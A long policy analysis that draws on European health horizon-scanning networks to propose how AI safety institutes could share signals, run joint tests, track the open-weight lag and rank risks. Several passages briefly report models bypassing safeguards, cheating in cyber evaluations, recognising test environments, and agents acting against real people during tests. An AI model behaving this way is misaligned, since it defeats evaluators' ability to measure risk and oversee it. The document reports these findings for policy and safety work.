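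Members share the costs, and a country has to commit a minimum sum to join. Counts of the first members differ. Rijksoverheid's *Minister Bruins* (2019), the Dutch government's notice of the launch, mentions the Netherlands and eight other countries, including Luxembourg. Two years later ECRI counted eight members, with a combined 73 million inhabitants. The current nine members are Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden and Switzerland. Luxembourg, one of the four countries KCE had designed the system for, is no longer on the list.

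IHSI pools more than KCE proposed in one respect, because its High Impact Reports contain a joint selection of medicines, based on scores from medical experts. Members still make their own choices from that selection. The Beneluxa Initiative's *The Beneluxa iniative identified thirteen impactful medicines suitable for joint HTA submission* explains that the initiative's members chose as a group, starting with more than 200 medicines that IHSI's reports had covered by January 2024. They picked 13 that they would like to assess together, using criteria such as whether the medicine was a new chemical substance and might change what doctors prescribe. They then invited the manufacturers to apply.

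Some work has stayed national, as predicted in the proposal. Belgium's health insurance institute later asked KCE how to better forecast spending on medicines, because forecasts based mainly on past trends did not capture expensive new products such as gene therapies. A shared database can alert the Belgian authorities to such a therapy, but someone in Belgium has to estimate its effect on a budget of more than €6 billion a year.

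IHSI took about five years to go from proposal to database. KCE published the proposal in April 2017, the organisation started in October 2019, ECRI got the contract in mid-2021 and the database followed in 2022. More than four of those years were spent agreeing, founding the organisation and choosing a contractor. IHSI also began with medicines alone. A working group then mapped how other systems scan for devices, as Ormstad and colleagues describe, and in June 2025 IHSI announced a feasibility study on devices for the end of that year. AI institutes could copy the division of labour, but they would need to set it up faster, because AI changes a lot in four years and ChatGPT was only a few weeks old at the end of 2022.

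### What the AI institutes have tested together

The AI Network's joint testing exercises belong to the middle level of the Copenhagen scheme, because their main purpose is to develop common methods. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes one exercise that tested whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages. The participants also wanted to make the testing itself more consistent and trustworthy. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The United States is the only network member not listed.

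Testing in many languages is a good candidate for joint work, because few institutes could do it properly alone. Evaluators have to judge whether a model's reply in Swahili or Korean is a real refusal or a polite opening followed by the forbidden instructions. A large institute in London or San Francisco could hire translators, but would still struggle to check their judgement. An institute with few engineers can contribute as much to this work as one with many.

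Another exercise, which UK AISI reported in July 2025, aimed to improve methods for testing whether agents leak sensitive information, help with fraud or pose cybersecurity threats. Sharing is attractive here for a different reason. Testing an agent requires a simulated office or computer network for it to act in, which takes skilled people a long time to build. If one institute builds a realistic environment and lends it to the others, they save that time, provided that nobody lets it leak to developers who might train their models on it.

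The UK–US evaluation of Kimi K3 came closer to producing a warning jointly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, so other governments had a first judgement before anyone with enough computing power could download the model and remove its restrictions.

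The two institutes used a public benchmark, ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks in June. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

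These results are useful but narrow. Because of the way the model was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, and its builders had deliberately included a route to the goal. When CAISI, the US institute, tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it covered software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics as well as cyber capabilities. The two institutes together covered fewer areas than CAISI had alone, probably because they were in more of a hurry.

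They also published a single set of scores under both names, without saying who had run which test or whether either had repeated the other's work. A third government should therefore count the assessment as one piece of evidence, not as two institutes agreeing. The same two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both American models, before their release in late 2024. But in 2026, UK AISI presented its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as its own work. The public record does not show whether the two governments have become less willing to cooperate on American models or simply no longer announce it.

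### Wasteful duplication and useful replication

EU member states used to waste effort by duplicating drug assessments. After a medicine was approved, each state assessed its medical value separately, using exactly the same data, according to the Belgian insurance institute NIHDI. A legal framework for joint assessments came into force in January 2025, and the European Commission published the first three in 2026. The Beneluxa Initiative's *Beneluxa statement on first Joint Clinical Assessment (JCA) reports* (2026) notes that the Irish centre prepared the first of them with a German institute. Two bodies therefore assessed evidence that more than two dozen might previously have assessed separately, and each country can still decide for itself whether to pay for the medicine.

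AI institutes similarly duplicate work when several of them read the same model announcements, sort the same research papers or write the same software for running tests. UK AISI reduced some of this duplication in 2024 by making its testing framework, Inspect, freely available, so a new institute does not have to write its own. Rerunning a public benchmark with the same software and settings also adds little, since it mostly catches clerical errors.

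Other repetition is worthwhile because a second institute may find a rare and dangerous ability that the first missed, even if the first did everything right. Suppose that Kimi K3's true success rate on the simulated attack is one in ten. An institute that made ten attempts would have about a 35 percent chance of seeing no successes, and it might report that the model could not complete the attack. If two institutes each made ten attempts and combined their results, the chance of missing the ability would fall to about 12 percent. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and the true rate could well be higher or lower than one in ten.

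A second team can also change the conditions. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent may use changes its measured capability. An institute with a larger budget could therefore find an ability that its partner had missed. UK AISI also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which is a good reason to have other people read the logs. Repeating a test is worth scarce staff time if the second team might plausibly get a different result, and if some government would act differently because of it. (Separate searches also make it less likely that all the institutes will overlook the same development.)

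On this view, the Belgian division of labour fits AI institutes reasonably well. They could pool the daily reading of public sources and the initial sorting of the results. A contractor could do this without access to unreleased models, which would avoid most problems with developers' confidentiality terms. A unit as large as the one KCE planned would require about one post from each of the AI Network's ten members, although nobody has worked out what the AI version would need. Each government would still decide what a signal means for its own country, for example whether its hospitals run software that a new model can attack.

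It would be riskier to divide the testing of models in the same way, with the Americans testing American models and the others relying on the results. The EuroScan agencies' unspoken worry about depending on one another is a stronger concern here. During the reported pause in the US institute's public reports, partners that had given up their own testing of American models would have depended on the private channels staying open. An institute that can no longer test a model also loses the skill to judge somebody else's test of it.

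### A trusted group or a broad network

Participants at the 2006 workshop also asked whether a small, focused group could achieve EuroScan's aims or the network should admit more members. The AI institutes face the same choice. The main advantages of a small group are speed and candour. Two institutes with an existing agreement produced the Kimi K3 assessment within a week, and ten governments are unlikely to clear a text that quickly. Developers are also more likely to tolerate institutes sharing results if they know everyone who will read them.

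But the strongest AI institutes, which would make up such a group, have the least to gain from pooling ordinary work. EuroScan's four busiest agencies supplied most of the database and presumably learned less from it than the agencies with one or two staff did. The UK has its own large national scanning centre and is not a member of IHSI. A group limited to the strongest institutes would leave out those that most need help, along with the people best placed to notice a problem that first appears in a language or market the strong institutes don't watch.

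Charging for membership, as IHSI does, partly solves the problem of uneven contributions. An agency that pays its share of a contractor no longer has to find time to enter records, and the other members no longer have to rely on it to do so. The drawback is that some governments stay away. In interviews with researchers about how to judge IHSI's performance, some members warned against reading too much into the number of countries that join, because that depends on their budgets and on whether they already have a good system. An equal fee in the AI Network would be hardest on Kenya, so the richer members would probably have to pay more than an equal share.

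The arrangement in Europe suggests that the institutes can work in groups of different sizes for different tasks. IHSI maintains a list for nine countries, and the smaller Beneluxa group picks a few medicines from it for closer work. The AI Network could likewise give all ten members a shared mailbox for finished reports and early signals, run by a paid unit, while two or three institutes at a time carry out urgent tests. Any member with relevant skills should be able to join a particular test, as Kenya and South Korea did in the language exercise. For this to work, the small group would have to tell the other members when it finds something, even if access rules prevent it from sharing the details. Otherwise the strongest institutes would soon stop using the mailbox, leaving the rest to exchange reports among themselves.

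## Finding signals early

Health agencies find new technologies by searching a regular list of sources, collecting suggestions from doctors and others, and asking manufacturers what they are working on. Searching (active identification) takes the most staff time. Waiting for suggestions (passive identification) takes less, but the suggestions often come late.

### Searching, waiting and asking

Of the 16 device-scanning systems that Ormstad and colleagues examined, five relied on hospitals, medical societies, consumers or developers to tell them about new devices. These five mostly heard about devices that regulators had already approved or that were about to go on sale, and only in specialties whose doctors took the initiative. Another five searched for devices themselves, in sources such as trial registers, conference abstracts, patents and funding databases, and aimed to find them before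 approval. The remaining six did both.

The English scanning centre also talks to manufacturers regularly. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) explains that the centre's analysts find medicines through trial registers, news and meetings with companies about their pipelines. They check the details in UK PharmaScan, a database that companies fill in. When companies never responded, the analysts estimated their medicines' launch dates from the phase, location and expected end of the trials.

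EuroScan's member survey gives the fullest picture of these habits. Gutierrez-Ibarluzea and colleagues emailed 42 questions to the members in February 2008 and updated the answers a year later. All 20 systems replied. Only two reported getting information from developers, compared with 11 that searched the internet and 15 that took suggestions.

The 10 percent figure probably understates contact with industry. In answer to another question, nine systems said they contacted companies, mainly to identify technologies. Perhaps most of them asked only about products they had already heard of. The questions covered what agencies did but not how early each method found anything, so the answers can't show which method works best.

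In June 2008 Gutierrez-Ibarluzea and colleagues also asked agencies to rate 62 internet sources from 1 (most relevant) to 9. Thirteen of 15 agencies replied, and 22 sources were rated relevant or highly relevant. These included general medical journals, the American and European drug regulators, and EuroScan's own database.

Agencies that drew up their own lists had agreed much less. Douw, Vondeling and colleagues (2003), in *Use of the Internet in Scanning the Horizon*, asked ten agencies in April 2002 which websites they scanned. Seven used the web to look for new technologies, and six of these gave full details. Each scanned 11 to 27 sites and spent two to eight hours a week on it. Together they covered 110 sites, but only 16 appeared on more than one agency's list. They also disagreed about how useful the common sites were. For example, one agency rated Reuters Health as highly important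 and two others rated it less important.

A ready-made list encourages agreement, so the agencies had not necessarily grown more alike by 2008. Douw and colleagues thought that differences in remit explained only part of the variation. Analysts mostly discovered new sites through colleagues or by following links, so personal habit probably explains much of the rest. This is partly good news for a network, because the agency that scanned 27 sites could easily have learned about the other 83 from the other agencies. AI safety institutes could start with a shared list of sources that shows which institutes read each one.

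### Earlier notice, weaker evidence

How far ahead an agency should look depends on how much time its customer needs. NICE takes at least 245 days to appraise a medicine after a formal referral, and needs time before that to choose and define its topics. Until November 2021 it received briefings 17 to 20 months before a medicine's expected approval or launch. It now accepts them up to 24 months ahead, which the scanning centre considers more realistic. To have the briefings ready, the centre tracks medicines that may be about five years from approval.

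Some early notices turn out to be wrong. Between April 2017 and October 2021 the centre sent NICE 693 topics. According to Khan and colleagues, NICE returned 27 of them for further monitoring, most often because they were too early. It suspended or ended work on another 137, about a fifth of the total, usually because the company had withdrawn its application for approval or decided not to send NICE any evidence. Companies made these decisions after the centre had sent its briefing, so its analysts could not have found them by reading more carefully.

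Even with a target, some warnings can be late. From 2012 to 2017, NICE wanted 20 months' notice of new drugs, and the centre's average each year was between 22 and 26 months. But Packer also reports that 22 to 33 percent of the audited topics missed their targets each year (the target for new uses of existing drugs was 15 months). An AI institute that publishes only its average notice could hide a similar share of late warnings.

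### Why drugs are the easiest to find

Of the 5,810 technologies that the English centre identified in those five years, 4,132 were pharmaceuticals and cell therapies. Another 750 were diagnostics and imaging, and 716 were devices and biotechnology. Only 212 were of other types, such as surgical procedures.

Demand explains part of this imbalance, because NICE wanted drugs to appraise. But in 2008–09, drugs made up half of the shared database even though only 14 of the 20 EuroScan systems covered them, while 18 covered devices and diagnostics. A more important reason is probably that drug makers leave a public trail of trials and regulatory filings. In 2002, the agencies could name only one device website that any of them considered highly important, and it had just begun to charge for access. A surgeon who changes an operation may leave no trail until the results appear in a journal.

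Someone may get an existing AI model to do something dangerous by giving it better tools or more computing power, and, as with a new surgical operation, nobody has to announce it. Institutes that watch only for new models would miss it. UK AISI has done some scanning beyond new models, analysing 177,000 tools for AI agents to find out what tasks agents perform.

### Letting software read first

Some of the larger health agencies now automate part of the search. IHSI's *Quality Management* describes how language-processing software extracts information for its database from regulatory filings, trial reports and company disclosures. Machine learning models categorise and rank the information, and specialists then check the results by hand. Written procedures for each field specify which sources are acceptable, which take precedence and how staff review the entry. IHSI uses only public data,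 and its members can see all the methods.

IHSI's service for nine countries uses software for the first reading, but IHSI gives no error rates. Specialists check what the software extracts, so they may never see a medicine it missed. An AI institute that uses language models to read papers and announcements could have an analyst check a random sample of the rejected items each week and count how many the model should have kept.

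### Where AI signals come from

Testing a model before its release gives an institute strong evidence early. Evaluators can choose the tasks and repeat them. But the notice is short (at most 30 days under the American order) and goes only to institutes with access to the model. The model may also recognise the test. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

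Developers publish their own results, usually with a new model or shortly before it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but planned to withhold the weights for two weeks while it finished safety evaluations, which gave other countries about two weeks' notice. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by the company's figures, the model slightly outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one benchmark for detecting software flaws, by 84.5 to 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, which requires working attacks, it scored far lower, 54.4 percent against 78.0. An analyst who saw only the first pair of numbers would have thought the two models equally dangerous. Developers' risk reports, which explain why a company considers a model safe enough to release, may contain results that nobody else has, but they have the same weakness because the company decides what to measure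 and publish.

Companies also test each other's models. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so an institute should repeat the test before relying on the result, which it can do because the model's weights are public.

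Open-weight releases are the only source that every institute can use without asking permission. But attackers can download the model on the same day, and testing takes weeks. After the release of GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) took 22 days to finish its assessment and 31 to publish its findings. It took 34 days to publish on GLM-5.3. Japan's institute followed on 30 October, 77 days after the release, and found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code (reported in 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 much more quickly, but their assessment still came out only four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights.

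Research papers may give the longest notice, since researchers can show that a method works before any company uses it. They also take the most sorting, because most lead to nothing. Some describe dangers that the standard tests miss. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 report on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software maintainers would want to know this, but the report appeared 11 weeks after the model's release.

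Incident reports are good evidence that something happened, but they come too late to help the first people affected. They are mainly useful as warnings that other models may behave the same way. Explaining an incident can take even longer. UK AISI, for example, first disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations, then published its analysis of the causes separately on 23 October 2026.

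A developer's employees may know about a worrying result months before anyone outside the company. Their reports will be rare and hard to check, partly because an employee who speaks up may lose their job or break a confidentiality agreement. An institute cannot search for such reports, so it can only offer a safe way to make them, much as health agencies put a suggestion form on their websites. It can then treat each report as a reason to question the developer or run a test.

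### How much warning the open-weight lag gives

Most countries have no early access to closed models, which people can use only through the developer. These countries still get some warning of dangerous capabilities, which have tended to appear in closed models before open-weight ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts this delay at four to seven months for cyber capabilities. The institute had measured a delay of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

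UK AISI ran open and closed models through the same tests, found the closed model that performed most like each open one, and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a lag of four months. The institute also used the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it later used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a lag of almost seven months. The institute considers this longer figure weaker evidence, because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

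Suppose a country has no agreement with any developer and many of its hospitals run outdated software. If its officials had waited for each open model to be released and then read the first American assessment of it, they would have learned about GLM-5.2 a month after attackers could download it. If they had instead treated the release of Opus 4.6 in February as their signal, they would have had four months to update the hospitals' software. If another institute had taken a month to test Opus 4.6 and tell them the result, three months would have remained, or nearly six if the longer estimate is right. Even seven months is less than NICE needs to appraise one medicine, so the officials would need to have decided beforehand what to do.

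The lag also depends on the tests used. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found a lag of about eight months across five subject areas, while UK AISI found five months on its short cyber tasks. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch AI's own index of cyber tests for GLM-5.3.

| Source | Published | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
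|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subject areas | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best models since January | General capabilities | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
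| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General capabilities | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber capabilities | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

All these figures compare overall performance, but an open model may sometimes succeed at a dangerous task well before its average performance catches up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts in July, about three months later. A government that worries about a single successful attack should therefore plan for less time than the average lag.

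The lag helps only if defenders use it. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Countries without access to the model could still benefit, but only after the software's makers had issued fixes and local organisations had installed them.

The most capable closed models have since moved further ahead. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberate route to the goal. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. UK AISI published results on GPT-6 Astra as early as 28 September. If the lag from that date is still four to seven months, an open model with similar abilities would appear between late January and late April 2027. Governments could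 use those rough dates for planning, but UK AISI cautions that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026.

### What to write down

A signal record has to be short because small agencies rarely have time to fill in a long one. The public part of a EuroScan database entry listed the technology's name and type, its intended patients, and the agency that supplied the entry. The English centre's records also list ongoing trials and expected regulatory dates.

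An AI record needs more detail about the evidence, because a model's score depends on the computing power it had, the number of attempts and whether its safeguards were on. It also needs a field for provenance, meaning where the signal came from and whether its holder found it independently. Without that, three institutes that had all read the same announcement could look like three separate discoveries. The Zero Energy result might produce this record:

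| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Date recorded | 1 December 2026 |
| System | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (closed weights) |
| What is new | Breaks into a well-secured simulated network without human help |
| Evidence and test conditions | Success in every completed run, with cyber safeguards disabled |
| Provenance | UK AISI's own tests |
| Confidence | High for the simulation, lower for real networks |
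| Expected wide availability | January to April 2027, if the lag is still four to seven months |
| Contact and next review | UK AISI's cyber team; review at the next major open-weight release |

Only the date, system, new development, provenance and contact should be compulsory. An analyst who has just seen something odd in a test log may not know when other models will be able to do it, and should be free to write "unknown" and send the record the same day. A second institute that sees the same thing should add its own evidence and provenance to the existing record, so that readers can tell how many institutes found it independently.

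## Filtering and ranking signals

A register that accepts incomplete records on the day someone notices a signal will soon hold more signals than its staff can test or write up. Health agencies have the same problem. *A tailored approach to horizon scanning for cancer medicines* (Soon, To and colleagues, 2023) began with 339 candidate medicines for three cancers in Australia and ended with 15. Agencies usually have to choose which candidates to drop before there is much evidence about any of them.

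### The criteria health agencies use

Filtering is quick and fairly crude. In all eight national systems that Lepage-Nefkens and colleagues compared, staff first select the medicines they expect regulators to authorise within the system's time horizon. Most systems then apply a few other criteria. Italy had no other written criteria, and an experienced pharmacist judged how each medicine might affect the health service. Analysts generally filter from their own knowledge, before they have collected much information about the product.

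In EuroScan's 2008–09 survey of its members, 12 of the 20 systems filtered signals in-house, five used a scientific board, three left filtering at least partly to the customer, and two consulted individual experts.

The usual criteria for prioritisation were disease burden, clinical benefit, cost and speed of adoption. Gutierrez-Ibarluzea and colleagues include inappropriate adoption in the last of these, since doctors may take up a device before anyone has shown that it works. Fewer agencies considered the strength of the evidence, the existence of alternatives, safety, or social, ethical and legal questions. Evidence and safety probably do little to separate one technology from another several years before launch, when the evidence on almost all of them is weak.

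The choice of criteria also depends on the customer. The Dutch health ministry scanned for medicines whose price it might negotiate, and its only explicit criteria were about cost. In Sweden a working group voted without preset criteria, which took less effort but made the choices harder to explain. The American system asked outside experts to score each product and gave every criterion equal weight. Its staff then read the experts' written comments before settling the final order, so a product could rank below one with a lower score. This made good use of the experts' knowledge, but an outsider could not work out the ranking from the scores.

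### Cost thresholds and the Belgian proposal

The Dutch ministry's analysts used a traffic-light scheme with fixed thresholds.

| | Green (low risk) | Amber (intermediate) | Red (high risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per patient per year | Up to €15,000 | €15,000–50,000 | Over €50,000 |
| Total cost per year | Up to €10 million | €10–40 million | Over €40 million |
| Possible growth in use | None | Up to double | More than double |

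When filtering, the analysts always assumed the worst case to avoid dropping an expensive medicine by mistake. They kept a medicine if it crossed a threshold on at least one line, then ranked the rest by number of red lights. They flagged 28 medicines in the round published in December 2015. They also considered factors outside the table, such as a negotiation's chance of success, and could move a medicine down the list if hospitals or regions had already fixed its price.

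Lepage-Nefkens and colleagues tried these thresholds on five medicines in Belgium. None was green on all three lines, even when the researchers assumed that only a fifth of eligible patients would take them. This is weak evidence that the thresholds are too low, because most of the candidates came from lists that other scanning systems had already shortened. The trial is more informative about the ranking rule. One medicine was green on both costs and red on growth, while another was red on total cost and amber on the other two lines. Each has one red light, so the rule ranks a cheap medicine that might spread level with one that could already cost Belgium more than €40 million a year.

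For the joint system, Lepage-Nefkens and colleagues proposed a broader set of criteria in three groups. The financial criteria are close to the Dutch ones. The therapeutic criteria cover quality of life, life expectancy, the inconvenience of treatment and how common the disease is. The organisational criteria cover changes to staffing, equipment and the place of care, and whether patients and doctors are likely to accept the product. Two or three clinical experts in each country would fill in an eight-line form, rating the potential impact on each line from 0 (none) to 3 (large) and giving their reasons.

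Each country would decide beforehand how much weight to give each criterion and what total score a medicine needs. The proposal repeats the traffic-light table with letters in place of the euro amounts, since a €40 million bill would be a greater burden for Luxembourg than for the Netherlands. AI institutes could similarly use the same form but set their own cut-offs.

### Two international panels

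The Belgian researchers left ranking to each country, but EuroScan had already tried ranking technologies internationally. In 2008, EuroScan and EUnetHTA, a network of European HTA agencies, produced a newsletter for policy makers. The organisers took recent entries from EuroScan's database, 104 for a pilot issue and 73 for the first regular issue, which covered 12 technologies. They grouped similar technologies in a spreadsheet and sent it to a panel of professional horizon scanners.

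Each panel member independently gave a technology up to ten points for its likely impact and up to five for whether it belonged in the newsletter and at what length. The organisers averaged the scores and sent the results to an editorial board for comment. Technologies with an average impact score of 7 to 10 were considered potentially highly significant, and those with 0 to 3 were considered low impact.

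This was more consistent than an informal discussion, because panel members answered the same questions about every technology. But the form gave zero points for both low and uncertain impact. A member who did not know whether a new device would change hospital staffing therefore gave it the same score as a colleague who was sure it would not. This rule disadvantages the earliest signals, about which people know least. Members also seem to have understood "major" benefit differently, and the procedure gave them no chance to discuss it.

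Forty readers of the pilot issue sent comments. Three quarters found it relevant, but only a little over half agreed that the articles dealt with substantial issues, and some pointed out that health services had already introduced several of the technologies. The organisers had put much more work into the scoring than into finding out what their readers needed. The panel could also choose only from what EuroScan's members had already selected for customers at home.

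For its High Impact Reports, IHSI uses a smaller panel of five medical experts, each with at least five years' experience in the relevant specialty. They rate each medicine from 0 (no impact) to 3 (high impact), based on how it may affect patients' health, the delivery of care, hospital infrastructure, access to treatment and costs. Medicines that score 2.2 or more generally go into the report. The method is simple enough to repeat across many specialties, and a government can quickly see which medicines passed. However, a single score doesn't show whether the experts agreed or had the same concerns.

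### Patients and doctors rank differently

Medical experts and patients may want different things. Soon and colleagues set up three panels of nine cancer specialists and a separate panel of seven consumer representatives, chosen partly for their experience of speaking for patients. The researchers proposed five criteria: toxicity, cost savings, quality of life, survival and strength of evidence. The consumers added a sixth, whether a medicine met a need that existing treatments did not.

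To weight the criteria, the researchers asked everyone to compare them in pairs, first for treatment meant to cure and then for treatment that could only slow the disease. In both cases, the doctors put survival first, while the consumers put toxicity and quality of life ahead of it. Seven people cannot represent all cancer patients, but the difference is large enough to change how medicines are ranked. A medicine that adds a few months of life with severe side effects would rank high with the doctors' weights and much lower with the consumers'.

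The weights are less exact than they look, and differences in their second decimal place are too unreliable to justify a ranking. The researchers checked whether people's answers contradicted each other, as they would if someone ranked survival above toxicity, toxicity above cost, and cost above survival. The measure of contradiction should normally stay below 0.10, but the researchers aimed for 0.25 because the comparisons were complicated. Only 44 percent of the doctors met even that looser target for curative treatment, compared with 80 percent for non-curative treatment.

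To shorten the search, the study's researchers left out trials with fewer than 100 participants, or 150 for lung cancer. A rule like this can easily remove every treatment for a rare cancer, so they let the doctors nominate missing medicines and checked the list against a commercial database and the Dutch scans. The weighting and rounds of voting took eight weeks, about as long as Z.ai took to replace GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3. AI institutes would have to settle their weights in advance and assess the signals themselves within days.

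The people who fill in the form for AI risks will mostly be evaluators who know the models well. A hospital's head of IT or a bank's fraud team may have quite different concerns, so the institutes should ask them about the criteria before scoring starts. They can do this without seeing sensitive test results. IHSI's directors were interested in involving patients too, but had not decided how to recruit them or whether to pay them.

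### Criteria for AI signals

The French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) published advice in 2026 on what evaluators should do first when time, computing power and expertise are short. According to UK AISI's summary, they should begin by identifying the decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. They should then run light tests to see whether there is anything to investigate, go deeper only if there is, and state the limitations in their report. INESIA's advice is about evaluations, but it applies equally well to ranking signals.

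Analysts should filter out very little at this point. They can discard duplicates, product news that shows no new capability or risk, and claims too vague to check. Health agencies also remove or postpone signals that are too far off, which is sensible when a drug needs years of trials. With AI, the date is often the most doubtful part of the record, so analysts should put signals that seem distant on a tracking list and review them when a related model appears. They should record a reason for each rejection, even if only in a few words, so that a colleague can reverse it later.

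Six criteria would cover most of what a government needs to know to rank the rest. People could score each criterion from 0 to 3, as on the Belgian form.

| Criterion | Definition | Example of a 0 | Example of a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | The harm if someone uses the capability successfully, or the model fails in the way described | A nuisance | Many deaths, or the loss of an essential service |
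| Number of actors enabled | How many people or groups could cause the harm who could not do so before | None | Anyone with basic skills and a few thousand dollars |
| Time until wide availability | How soon people can use the capability without the developer's permission | More than two years | Already possible |
| Reversibility | How far anyone could repair the harm or withdraw the capability afterwards | Fully, within days | Not at all |
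| Strength of evidence | How well tests or observations support the claim | One unchecked report | Two teams found it independently in realistic tests |
| Whether anyone can act | Whether some identifiable body could reduce the risk in time | Nobody | A body with the power to act and a measure ready |

Some of these resemble the medical criteria. Severity, like burden of disease, concerns how much people suffer, and speed of adoption is close to time until wide availability. Reversibility has no real equivalent among the common medical criteria, probably because a health service that regrets buying a drug can stop buying it, whereas nobody can take back an open model's weights once people have downloaded them. The closest medical parallel to the last criterion is the Dutch practice of moving a medicine down the list when there was no price left to negotiate.

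The first four criteria measure how much a signal would matter if it were true. The other two are better for deciding what to do about it, so all six should not be added together. A severe danger with weak evidence would get a middling total, even though it should get a quick test. If the evidence is already strong and somebody can act, the institute should tell them and leave further testing until later. A signal that scores low on the first four can wait, however good the evidence.

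A signal can be worth keeping even when nobody can act on it. Countries may be unable to act only because they haven't prepared, and a warning gives them a reason to start. Action that is out of reach for one country may also be easy for another. For example, a software company's home government can telephone the company. The network could therefore score the first five criteria jointly and leave the last to each member. Everyone should be able to answer "unknown", and whoever adds up the scores should treat that as a question to answer, never as a zero.

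The October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each might score 10 in total: 2 for severity, 3 for the number of actors, 3 for time (the weights are public) and 2 for reversibility, since an update closes the hole but does not bring back stolen data. A hypothetical signal, from one unrepeated test in which a closed model gives an expert useful advice on making a virus spread more easily, might score 8: 3 for severity, 1 for actors, 1 for time and 3 for reversibility.

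Firefox ranks first by total score, but a panel that considered severity before anything else would rank the virus first. I don't see a weighting that everyone would accept.

The two signals also call for different decisions. Browser makers and cybersecurity agencies need the first, while the second concerns the developer and whoever is responsible for biosecurity. INESIA's advice suggests making a separate list for each decision, so that the two signals never compete for a place. Lepage-Nefkens and colleagues expected something similar in health, where a country might keep one list for price negotiations and another for research. Both lists still need the same evaluators' time, but a manager can divide it openly.

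### What an average hides

A panel with good criteria can still miss a warning because of how it combines its scores. This could happen in a hypothetical panel of five that rates signals from 0 to 3, takes the plain average and uses IHSI's cut-off of 2.2.

| Signal | Five ratings | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 2.0 | Fails |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2.2 | Passes |

Signal A fails even though three of the five members gave it the highest possible rating. Signal B passes with only one such rating because nobody thought it unimportant. Averaging favours signals that members mildly agree are important. It also gives the member who rated A at 0 a lot of influence, since a 1 from that member would have raised A's average to 2.2.

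The panel might be right to reject signal A, because the member who gave it 0 may know that the test had a bug. But the three who gave it 3 may be cyber specialists who understand the attack, while the other two work on something else. The average is the same in both cases, so the panel should record all five ratings, with a sentence explaining each. When ratings differ by two or more points, a short conversation will often show whether the members disagree about the facts or about what matters.

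Raters should write down their ratings before discussing them, because otherwise the group tends to adopt the most senior person's opinion. The Australian doctors voted without knowing who else was on the panel, then saw the combined results before voting again. This protects people from a forceful colleague, but someone who sees only the combined results may still give up a correct minority view without hearing any argument against it.

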